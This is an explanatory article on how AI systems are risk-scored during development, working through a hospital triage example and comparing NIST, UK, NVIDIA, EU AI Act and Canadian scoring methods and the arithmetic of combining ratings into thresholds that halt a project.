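# Risk scoring of AI systems during development, and thresholds that halt a project

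## Risk scores, risk tolerance and halting: the basic terms

Risk scoring of AI systems means rating how much harm a system could do, and how likely that harm is, while people are still designing, building and testing it. The organisation then compares the rating with a limit it set beforehand. If the rating is over the limit, the organisation may change, delay or abandon the system. Hospitals, government departments and companies use such scores for ordinary AI products. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) mostly set limits on a model's capabilities rather than on a risk score, but they also have to decide where to set those limits and what happens when a model exceeds them.

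### One model, scored three times

Suppose a hospital wants a model for triage, which means ranking the patients in its emergency department by urgency. This example uses invented numbers and the scoring method from the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a guide for public-sector teams that build or buy AI.

The team begins by listing hazards. A *hazard* is a specific way in which a system could cause harm. In triage, a ranking model could cause two well-known hazards, under-triage and over-triage. According to *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, under-triage may delay staff in recognising that a patient needs closer watching, while over-triage may add to crowding and use up scarce resources.

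*Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical guidelines, defines it in nearly the same way in *Framing Risk* (2023): a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. So a dreadful hazard can carry little risk if it almost never happens. (The UK toolkit has a looser usage, in which "a risk" is a possible future event that affects an organisation's objectives. That is closer to a hazard.)

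Next the team rates each hazard. Under the UK method, the team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A likelihood of 1 means a probability under 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 means above 80%. Impact runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The product is a *risk score*, which in general is a number or level that a fixed procedure assigns to a system or hazard so that people can compare risks.

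A percentage is of little use until the team has specified the event and the period it covers. The hospital chooses one year of operation. For under-triage, the event is that at least one patient dies or suffers lasting damage because the model ranked them too low. The team rates this 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact, a score of 15. For over-triage, the event is that other patients wait noticeably longer. The team rates this 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, a score of 6. These scores describe the *initial risk*, the risk before the team applies any safeguards. The hospital's board decided months ago that no model with a hazard scoring over 8 may go into operation, so this model cannot go live as it stands.

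The first safeguard is a nurse who reads each ranking and can overrule it. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings and often see them as more objective than humans. A tired nurse may well go along with the list, so the team lowers the likelihood of under-triage only from 3 to 2, and the score falls to 10. This is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards, and it is still too high.

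So the team changes the design. The nurse now ranks the patients first, and the model can only move patients up the list. The model can still cause under-triage, for instance if nurses grow careless because they expect it to catch their mistakes, but the team judges this rare. Over-triage becomes more likely, because every change the model makes now moves a patient up.

| Hazard | No safeguards | Nurse can overrule | Model can only move patients up |
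|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (impact 5) | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Over-triage (impact 2) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Both scores are now 8 or lower, so the hospital proceeds. The second row shows why the team has to rate every hazard again after each change, including hazards the change was not meant to address.

In a hazard log from the NHS, England's public health service, staff enter an "unmodified" rating for each hazard, the mitigations they propose, a modified rating that takes those into account, and the owner of the residual risk. RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, requires further controls when it finds the initial risk of a healthcare IT system unacceptable. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that the assessment is a legal duty for both the developer of a digital technology, under the standard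 DCB0129, and the organisation that adopts it, under DCB0160. It makes sense to bind both because, as NIST points out, developers often do not know how others will use their system.

### An estimate, a choice and an action

The hospital's limit of 8 began as the board's judgement that treating the sickest patients sooner was worth some chance of harm, up to a point. That point is its *risk tolerance*, the most risk an organisation is prepared to accept in pursuit of its aims. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on estimated risk, in terms of likelihood and severity, that triggers a set response when exceeded. Here the limit is a residual score of 8 for any one hazard, and the response is to delay release until the score comes down. If a board has a tolerance in mind but never states it as a threshold, nobody on the project knows how much risk is too much. The UK toolkit, which mostly uses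 the term "risk appetite", asks for sign-off by the departmental board and describes defining that appetite as the most challenging part of any such exercise.

A *breach* is a finding that a system is over a threshold. The score of 10 was a breach. Under some rules, doubt about whether a system is over the threshold is also a breach. Suppose the hospital's test records include too few critically ill patients for the team to tell whether the likelihood of under-triage is 1 or 2, so the score could be either 5 or 10. There is no breach if the rule covers only scores that the team has established. But if the rule requires the team to rule out a score over 8, there is a breach, and the hospital has to act even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

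A *halt* stops some or all work on a system, or its release, either permanently or until a condition is met. After the score of 10, the hospital halted the release but continued the design work. It had other options. The UK toolkit groups responses to risk into four types: avoid the exposure altogether, limit it, transfer some of it to a third party better placed to manage it, or accept it. Only avoidance amounts to a halt, and the toolkit reserves it mainly for cases where both the potential impact and the cost of mitigation are too high.

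A risk score is an estimate, a risk tolerance is a choice, and a halt is an action. People arguing about whether an AI project should go ahead often confuse the three, and it matters which one they disagree about. Two doctors at the hospital might disagree about whether the likelihood of a serious under-triage is 2 or 3, which more testing could settle. Or they might agree that it is 2 but disagree about whether a 5% to 20% chance of killing or maiming someone in a year is acceptable, which no amount of test data will settle. They might also agree on both points and still argue about whether to stop the project or add another safeguard.

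Data can inform the choice by showing what happens without the model. NIST lists the lack of a human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, but researchers have measured one for triage. *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm*, a 2021 study, trained a model on 22,272 patient encounters from a single institution and then followed new patients. Staff working with the model mis-triaged 0.9% of patients, compared with 1.2% under the traditional system. The difference is small and may not carry over to another hospital or another model. If it did, keeping the model out would also harm some patients, and a board that set its risk tolerance by comparing the model with perfect triage would be using the wrong baseline.

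An organisation can have a risk score, a risk tolerance or a halt without the other two. ELFT's *Risk Grading Matrix* (2022), from an NHS trust in East London, sets out only a score. Staff multiply consequence by likelihood, use the result to find the level of the organisation that should manage the risk, and enter it in a register. None of the six steps involves stopping work or deciding how much risk is too much. The hospital's board could set a tolerance without a score by declaring that no patient will be made to wait on the basis of software output alone. A project can also halt for reasons unrelated to either, such as when the money runs out or the supplier withdraws the product.

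The awkward case is a hospital that has a risk score and a risk tolerance but no way to halt the project. The team records the score of 10 and the limit of 8 but launches on schedule because nobody present has the authority to stop it, and the hospital's records look almost identical to those of the careful hospital.

### The stages of development

The stage at which a team scores a system affects what the team can know about it, so it helps to have fixed names for the stages. During *design*, the hospital decides what the model will rank, what information it will use, and who will see the list. During *data collection*, the hospital gathers past patient records, and may find that some groups hardly appear in them. During *training*, developers fit the model to those records. During *testing*, they compare its rankings with outcomes they kept out of training, and perhaps run it alongside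 the nurses for a few weeks without showing them the results. At *release*, staff begin using the model, possibly in one department first. *Operation* is everything after that, including monitoring, updates and eventual retirement.

A score at the design stage is mostly expert judgement, since there is no model to test. By the testing stage, the team has error rates. NIST cautions that risk measured early may differ from risk measured later, that some risks stay latent until a system changes, and that laboratory results may not match those in real use. The UK toolkit states that an AI system has no final version to validate against. It suggests reassessment, for example, after trial releases or when developers update the underlying model.

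An organisation can decide whether to go ahead with a system before testing it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places the first such decision after the organisation understands the system's purpose, setting and likely effects, but before detailed measurement begins. The hospital could have dropped its plan at that point, before collecting data or building a model.

### Where the practice comes from

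Nearly all of these terms and methods began outside AI. Safety engineers kept hazard logs and rated hazards by severity and likelihood long before anyone applied the method to machine learning, and some industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, later adopted numerical limits. Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from general risk management. NIST adapted its definition of risk partly from ISO 31000, an international standard on managing risk of any kind, and took its definition of residual risk from a companion glossary, ISO Guide 73. The UK toolkit applies the Orange Book, the British government's general handbook on risk, to AI projects. The English hospital rules also predate the current wave of AI. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the standard for adopters, covers health IT in general. It remains in force, but NHS England is reviewing both it and the developers'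 standard, and closed a consultation on the two on 11 September 2026.

In the United States, the main reference for managing AI risk is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST released on 26 January 2023 after Congress called for it in a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions: govern (set up policies and responsibilities), map (understand the system and its setting), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them).

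The framework leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. Under the map function, organisations determine and document their tolerances. Under the measure function, they demonstrate before deploying a system that its residual risk does not exceed that tolerance. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe a figure, because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and changes over time. It does say, in a single sentence, that development should cease where risks are unacceptable. Where no rules or sector guidelines exist, NIST asks organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves.

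This position is defensible for a document that has to serve both a hospital and a maker of spam filters. But knowing that an organisation follows the framework is little help in judging how much risk it accepts. One hospital could set its limit at 8 and another at 15, and both could document the choice properly, yet they would reach opposite decisions about the nurse-checked model with its score of 10. NIST partly acknowledges this difficulty, writing that where the problem of specifying a tolerance remains unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable".

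NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes in the online edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023). In August 2026 that edition still carried a notice that the revision was in progress. The deletions would affect parts of the framework, such as a category on workforce diversity under the govern function, but the passages that define risk, tolerance and residual risk mention none of the three subjects. NIST has not yet replaced the 2023 text, but it has added a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

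Even the term "artificial intelligence" may not be stable. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term with "superintelligence". NIST's main topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but as of a 30 September 2026 update it still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

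## What goes into a score: application, scale, autonomy and harm

The hospital team in the triage example rated likelihood and impact directly. Most teams can't do that well at the design stage, before any testing, but they do know what the system is for, roughly what it will be able to do, and whether a person will approve its actions. Many scoring methods therefore use those facts as stand-ins for risk.

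### NVIDIA's three ratings

The chip company NVIDIA, which also releases AI models for others to build on, has a compact method of this kind. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a preliminary assessment that takes place during design. The team rates the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its level of autonomy. The highest of the three ratings becomes the model's level, from MR1 to MR5 (for "model risk"). The version applicable from August 2025 gives these examples:

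| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation engine, machine translation | Model that answers requests through an interface | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, financial services, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
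| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document safeguards and test results, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment; head of the business unit approves |
| MR5 | No example | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment; independent committee approves |

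An agent is a system that takes actions instead of only returning an answer. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with object detection, which means finding and labelling things in an image. Suppose a shop uses it to monitor stock, and the model only reports to staff. Retail, object detection and autonomy each rate 1, so the model is MR1. If a hospital uses the same type of model to detect surgical instruments, capabilities and autonomy still rate 1, but healthcare rates 3, so that model is MR3. If the shop has its detector monitor the entrance as an agent that acts without anyone's approval, autonomy rates 5 and the shop's model becomes MR5.

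The first two results are sensible. The third looks odd beside them, because the shop's door camera now needs a committee's approval while the operating theatre's detector needs only documentation and periodic review. Missing a clamp left inside a patient can kill, but wrongly locking a door is usually just a nuisance. Simkin and colleagues claim only that the autonomous version is riskier than a supervised one in the same shop, which is surely right. But the levels will sometimes give the wrong order if they are used to rank all products by risk.

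The level describes initial risk, so ordinary safeguards do not lower it. Perception software for a self-driving vehicle stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly and has a backup. A team can lower the level only by narrowing what the model may do. For example, testing an MR5 model under well-defined conditions and then technically preventing its use outside them may lower it to MR4. Models at the top two levels then undergo a detailed assessment, which scores individual hazards with a separate formula. No level forbids a project. The company gives its own AI ethics committee as an example of an independent committee.

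### Application

Intended use is mostly a way to guess severity, because mistakes in hospitals tend to hurt people more than mistakes in shops. NVIDIA's industry ratings are coarse, since healthcare includes both surgery and appointment reminders. NVIDIA also gives the lowest industry rating to a model with no intended industry, so a text generator for general use is rated MR2, lower than the same generator intended for a clinic. The most general models still get a high capabilities rating, because having many undefined capabilities rates a 5.

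The European Union's AI Act sorts systems almost entirely by application, and it mostly names specific uses instead of industries. It bans a few uses outright, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly because of the rating. Below the bans is a high-risk class with two routes into it, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) treat separately. The first covers products that EU safety law already regulates, and AI that serves as a safety component in them. The second covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which fall into eight areas. Thinking Inc's *EU AI Act High-Risk AI Systems*, a guide for company boards, lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Chatbots and some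 other systems carry only transparency duties, and most remaining software carries fewer still.

The hospital's triage model would be high-risk, because the list includes triage of emergency patients. This classification involves no calculation, and better test results would not change it. The developer may go ahead, but has to manage the risks, arrange for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the Act. Of the classes and levels in the NVIDIA, EU and Canadian schemes, only the EU's prohibited class is enough by itself to rule a system out.

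Two methods can rate the same application very differently. NVIDIA gives education a 2, the same score as agriculture. The Act classifies software that decides university admissions as high-risk, but not software that books lecture halls.

Sorting by application works only if somebody describes the application fully. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's briefing, calls "intended purpose" a critical concept that companies often leave underdeveloped. Providers have to state it consistently in all their materials and, if a system has several possible uses, describe those too. ServiceNow's *Risk assessment methodologies*, the vendor's own documentation, describes a commercial compliance product that also relies on this description, automatically assigning an initial risk class mainly from what an employee enters under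 "Use and Purpose".

An honest entry such as "digitises handwritten documents" may still reveal little about risk, because it can describe both harmless and harmful uses. The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023) gives the example of software that turns handwriting into text. In an archive, the software is unlikely to have a material impact on anyone. If an agency uses it on paper application forms, however, it may misread some people's handwriting and hurt their chances of getting a service.

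Specialists have also had trouble applying the classes. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), a study by the German initiative appliedAI, classified more than 100 AI systems from company functions such as marketing, production and purchasing. It put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class. The class of the other 40% was unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Companies without legal specialists would probably have been unsure about more systems. The study used the Commission's 2021 draft and Parliament's discussions of early 2022, so the 40% does not measure confusion about the final law.

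The confusion has probably not gone away, though. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which dates from after the Act entered into force, used legal expertise, language models and manual checks to classify the riskiest use at each of 628 German startups. It describes the legal categories as well defined, but finds little evidence on how they apply to real systems. The Commission's guidelines might help, but they were still a draft, out for consultation until 23 June 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). The same law firm puts the possible fine for breaking the Act's rules at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so companies have good reason to want a clear answer.

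### Capabilities and autonomy

A capabilities rating covers what a model could do outside its intended use. This matters most for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list the uses in advance. NVIDIA prefers its three criteria to a threshold on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Oxford Martin AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, argues that risk tiers should go beyond capability assessments and also consider how capabilities might become threats in deployment, including what users are able to do. For example, a model's ability to suggest new molecules is more dangerous when the user is a trained chemist with a laboratory than when the user is a curious teenager.

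The New Zealand Government guide warns that very simple algorithms can do as much harm as complex ones, depending on the context. NVIDIA's autonomy scale handles simple algorithms poorly because it combines whether a system is predictable with whether anyone checks it. For example, a fixed rule that cuts off a family's benefits overnight is deterministic, which suggests a 2 for autonomy, but it acts without anyone's approval, which suggests a 5.

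An autonomy score should measure the chance that a person catches a mistake before it does damage. Canada's federal government uses a simpler two-value scale, on which officials record whether a system makes an administrative decision itself (full automation) or contributes to one that an officer makes (partial automation). Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, partially automated systems must still be assessed, even if they only show an officer a score or a summary of a client's file.

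That breadth is sensible, because a human in the process may do very little, like the tired nurse in the hospital example. Regulators have similar doubts. The *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, states that how well human oversight of automated decision-making (ADM) works depends significantly on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports evidence that organisations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently.

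"A human approves each decision" is weak evidence on its own. A team would do better to record how long reviewers have for each case, what they see besides the model's output, and how often they overrule it. Overrides are easy to count once a system is running. Draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) require departments to document them, along with complaints and unexpected impacts. A low override rate could mean that the model is good or that the reviewers have stopped checking. To tell which, the team could slip in some cases where it already knows the model is wrong.

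### Harm, and Canada's questionnaire

Some methods have people rate the harm itself, and Canada's is the most detailed of those described here. It applies when a federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers screening job applicants' résumés and estimating the probability of fraud, but not spam filters or experiments that affect no real clients.

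According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated on 28 May 2026, officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The points come from six groups of questions:

| Group | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

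Harm appears mainly in the impact group. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the 2025 questionnaire, in which officials rate the possible effects on people's rights, on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, on their health, on their economic interests, and on the environment. Each rating has four steps, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Officials also rate how long the effects could last, whether they could be reversed, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

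Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways for clients to appeal. The tool deducts 15% from a project's risk score only if the project earns at least 80% of those points. For example, a project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III and stays there if it has 61 safeguard points. One more safeguard point would put it above the 80% threshold, reducing its risk score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moving it down to Level II.

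That one point matters because the level determines what the department must do. The requirements in this table come from the November 2024 draft amendments:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | System may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
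| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At every level, the department must give clients plain-language notice that an automated system is involved and publish an explanation of how it works. From Level II, the department must also explain the particular decision to any client whose application fails, and analyse how the system might affect different population groups. Staff at Levels III and IV need recurring training that covers the technical side of the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable. The earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*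 required no approval for systems at Level I or II.

The questionnaire is more thorough than NVIDIA's three ratings, but its points are distributed strangely. Questions about data can add 55 points, slightly more than all the questions about impact. A system that got the maximum for both impact and type of decision, and nothing in the other groups, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That would put it in Level II, which is labelled "moderate" and doesn't require a person to make the final decision. A real system that harmful would almost certainly pick up points elsewhere, for instance for using personal information, but the scoring doesn't guarantee that it would reach a higher level.

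Missing knowledge also lowers the score, because officials who don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. In New Zealand's guide, by contrast, an "unsure" in the initial screening leads to the full assessment, just as a "yes" does. The New Zealand rule is safer because teams know least at the start, when a low score is most likely to mislead. Canada partly makes up for the weakness of its rule by requiring a second assessment before the system goes into production.

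The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning tool that helps officials prioritise active claims. Under an older version of the questionnaire, the tool scored 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards, with no deduction. This low score put it at Level I, which at the time meant no expert review and no notice to the people whose claims it sorted.

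A harm rating can also mislead by counting harm to the wrong party. On the UK Government's *Ethics Transparency and Accountability Risk Potential Assessment Form*, project leaders rate the consequences of failure from very low to very high in five areas. Only one is about the public, and it also includes interest from pressure groups and the media. The other four are political interest, change to the organisation, dependence on other projects, and money. Project leaders also give overall ratings for consequences and complexity, then plot the two on a grid. A minister could reasonably want to know all of this, but a little-known system that ruins a few hundred lives could get low ratings in four of the five areas.

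### Deployment scale

*Deployment scale* means how many people or decisions a system will affect, or how many times it will be used. These counts can differ enormously. A hiring tool might have one user, a recruiter, who applies it to 10,000 people. A system's mistakes can also harm people who never use it, such as the child of someone wrongly refused a loan. The number of people affected is usually the best of the three counts for a score meant to reflect harm.

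Neither NVIDIA's three ratings nor the UK form includes any of these counts. New Zealand's list of factors covers who might be affected and how long and severe the impact could be, but not how many people might be affected. Canada comes closer, since officials state what proportion of clients the system will cover, but a proportion is a poor measure of scale. A system that handles all of a programme's 200 clients falls in the top band, while one that handles one million of a programme's ten million clients falls in the bottom band. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does treat a large number of clients as a reason to review an assessment more often.

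Under the EU's AI Act, scale matters mainly when the Commission considers adding a use to the list of high-risk uses. It must then weigh how widely such systems are used and whether they could harm many people. A company checking its own product against the list does not have to consider how many people the product affects. For general-purpose models, reach is one criterion for finding a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes high reach once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their recommender systems.

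The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) includes the number of people affected in its risk score. A team estimates how many people the system would affect, directly or indirectly, over time if the project scaled as well as it could. The team converts this estimate to a score and adds it to scores for the gravity and likelihood of the harm, which each carry double weight. The total runs from 2.5 to 10, which is consistent with scales of 1 to 4 for gravity and for likelihood, and 0.5 to 2 for the number of people. On those scales, going from a handful of people to the whole world would add at most 1.5 points.

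There are good reasons to keep that weight small or leave scale out. Developers often can't predict scale, especially when anyone can download the model. The framework's weights also partly reflect the moral argument that a grave violation of rights is no less grave because it affects only one person. But a method that ignores how many people are affected gives the same score to a pilot in one town and a national system. Scoring each system separately may also miss their combined scale. Oxford Martin AIGI notes that discussion of risk management at frontier developers often focuses on individual companies, although society bears the risk from all of them together.

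NVIDIA does treat scale as something to control later on. Simkin and colleagues list possible safeguards that include capping how many requests users can make, and giving access to a limited audience first, then widening it as the company learns more about the risks. These are good ways to limit scale, but a team with an MR1 model has little reason to consider them.

### A billion users or fifty patients

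A video recommender with a billion users can score lower than a triage model that a remote clinic uses on fifty emergency patients a year. Under NVIDIA's method, the recommender is MR1 because entertainment, recommendation engines and models that only return an answer all rate 1, while the clinic's model is MR3. The EU's AI Act also puts the clinic's model higher, because its high-risk list includes triage but not video recommendation.

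As an invented example, suppose the recommender seriously harms one user in a million each year, perhaps by repeatedly showing someone with an eating disorder videos that make it worse. The triage model seriously harms 2% of its patients each year. The clinic can then expect one victim a year and the video site a thousand, but each patient's risk is 20,000 times that of each viewer.

Which system should get the higher score depends on the aim. The clinic's triage model is clearly worse if the aim is to protect each person from an unreasonable risk, but the recommender is worse if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible. The 2022 framework blends the two aims. A team might rate the recommender 1 for gravity, since its typical effect is trivial, 4 for likelihood and 2 for the number of people, a total of 7. It might rate the triage model 4 for gravity, 2 for likelihood and 0.5 for people,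 a total of 6.5. Without the count of people the totals would be 5 and 6, so including it reverses the order. A second team could fairly give the recommender more than 1 for gravity, because of that one user in a million, which would widen the gap.

The wording of a hazard can also bring scale into a score. On the UK toolkit's scale, the hospital team rated the chance of at least one death or lasting injury in a year. The recommender is practically certain to harm someone, so it rates 5 for likelihood. The clinic's model has about a 64% chance of harming at least one of its fifty patients, which rates 4. If the team instead rates the risk to any one person, both systems rate 1, because a 2% risk and a one-in-a-million risk both fall in the lowest band, under 5%.

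It is better to report two figures, the risk to one person and the number of people the system is expected to harm, and to let either one raise the level. The clinic's model would then stay at MR3, but the recommender's MR1 would be hard to defend, because at that level the team only has to document its test results.

Both figures are hard to obtain. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a harm affects fewer than one person in a million, a team has to follow about three million people and find no cases. For a 2% risk it needs about 150 people, which is three years of patients for this clinic. The video site could reach three million users in a limited release, but it would also have to recognise any cases, and its viewing data may not distinguish people whom the videos are making ill from people who watch a lot of them.

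## How ratings are combined into one number

After rating a hazard's likelihood and severity, a team needs a rule for combining the two ratings into one score, because a limit such as the hospital's 8 applies to a single number. The team can multiply the ratings, add them or take the higher one. Or it can look up the combination in a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a preassigned level in each cell.

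These rules can disagree badly. Here are three invented hazards, rated from 1 to 5, with a matrix whose designers decided that the worst severity always counts as high:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Sum | Highest rating | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | High |
| Middling harm | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | Medium |
| Constant nuisance | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Low |

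Multiplying the ratings ranks the moderate harm first, taking the highest rating ranks it last, and adding the ratings produces a three-way tie. Only the matrix separates the rare catastrophe from the frequent nuisance, because its designers chose to rank them differently.

### What each rule assumes and hides

Multiplying is valid for real quantities, which ratings are not. A 10% chance of harming 50 people amounts to five *expected victims*, the average number if the same situation arose many times. Multiplying ratings assumes that a 4 stands for twice as much as a 2. It also gives very different hazards the same score. In the five-by-five grid in *General aviation policy framework appendix B*, from the CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, a rare event with very high impact scores 5, and so does an almost certain event with very low impact. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk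 Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns safety checks in radiotherapy, warns that multiplying can give middling ratings too much weight, so a higher product need not mean a higher risk. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that if a scale starts at 0, a single 0 makes the whole product 0, whatever the other ratings are.

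Adding ratings treats a point on one scale as equal to a point on any other. This can be reasonable if each step on every scale multiplies the real quantity by the same factor, such as ten, because adding the levels then ranks hazards in the same order as multiplying the quantities would. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 adds ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, and Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. A total of 6 or less calls only for ordinary quality management, while each total from 7 to 10 has its own, increasingly strict set of requirements.

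A sum of many ratings tends to hide a single extreme one. Suppose a team scores an AI agent out of 100 on ten equally weighted factors. Nine scores of 5 and one of 95 average 14, the same as ten scores of 14. *AURA* (2025), a method for rating the actions of AI agents, uses a weighted sum but also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread across factors and settings. This second figure can reveal an action that has a low average score but serious risk in one or two areas.

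Taking the highest rating avoids this problem, since nothing can offset the worst factor. But the other ratings then add nothing to the score. A system with one 5 and four 1s gets the same score as a system with five 5s, and a team that fixes four of five serious problems sees no improvement in its score.

The combined score also depends on where in the calculation a team takes the worst case. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that tests general-purpose models on many items, each under several conditions. Its worst-case setting keeps only the lowest safety score for each item, but then averages those scores across a group of items. If the lowest score is 90 for 99 items and 0 for one, the group still scores 89.

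The same dashboard can combine a model's safety score *s* with its capability score *c*, using a weighted geometric mean: *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. The weight *w* is a setting on the dashboard, and a higher result means a safer model. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 70 gets 90 if *w* is 0, 52 if *w* is 0.5 and 30 if *w* is 1, even though its test results are the same in each case.

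A risk matrix requires no arithmetic, so its designers can give a rare catastrophe whatever rating they think it should have. The method works only if they judged every cell well, and it hides differences between risks in the same cell. In an example from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on general-purpose AI, the top severity level means a death or more than $10 million in damage, so one death and 10,000 deaths get the same level. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes the same problem in the oil industry, where one matrix treats losses of $20 million and $50 billion alike.

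Some methods mix the rules. *KYA* (2026), another scoring method for AI agents, adds up some factors and takes the highest value of others. For example, it treats an agent's security capabilities as separate powers and adds them up. An agent that can both delete files and send payments is more dangerous than one that can do only one of those things, but two labels for the same power shouldn't count twice. *KYA* also sets ceilings, so once an agent has 60 points for its capabilities, another capability doesn't change its score.

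### NVIDIA's hazard formula

NVIDIA uses the highest-rating rule for its five preliminary levels. For individual hazards, Simkin and colleagues give a formula that both multiplies and adds:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The team chooses one value for each factor:

| Factor | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability: 1 | Low: 2; medium: 3 | High: 4 |
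| Duration | Transient: 0.5 | Intermittent: 1 | Permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative: 0.5 | Rapid: 1 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable: 0.5 | Hard to detect: 1 | Latent fault: 2 |
| Predictability | Localised: 0.5 | Uniform: 1 | Random: 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Suppose people could use a text generator to spread disinformation. The team rates the frequency as high (4), the hazard as permanent (2) and instantaneous (2), and its occurrence as hard to detect (1) and random (2). The initial score is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

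The team then adds three safeguards. It blocks harmful prompts, which it expects to reduce the frequency to very low (1). It limits how many requests each user can make, so any harm builds up gradually (0.5). It watermarks the output, which makes the disinformation easy to detect (0.5). The residual score is 1 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

Most of the reduction comes from the first safeguard, blocking prompts, which lowers the score from 48 to 12. Limiting requests then lowers it to 7.5, and the watermark to 6.25. If the filter lowered the frequency only from high to medium, the residual score would be 18.75, three times as high. The final number therefore depends heavily on one judgement about how well the filter works.

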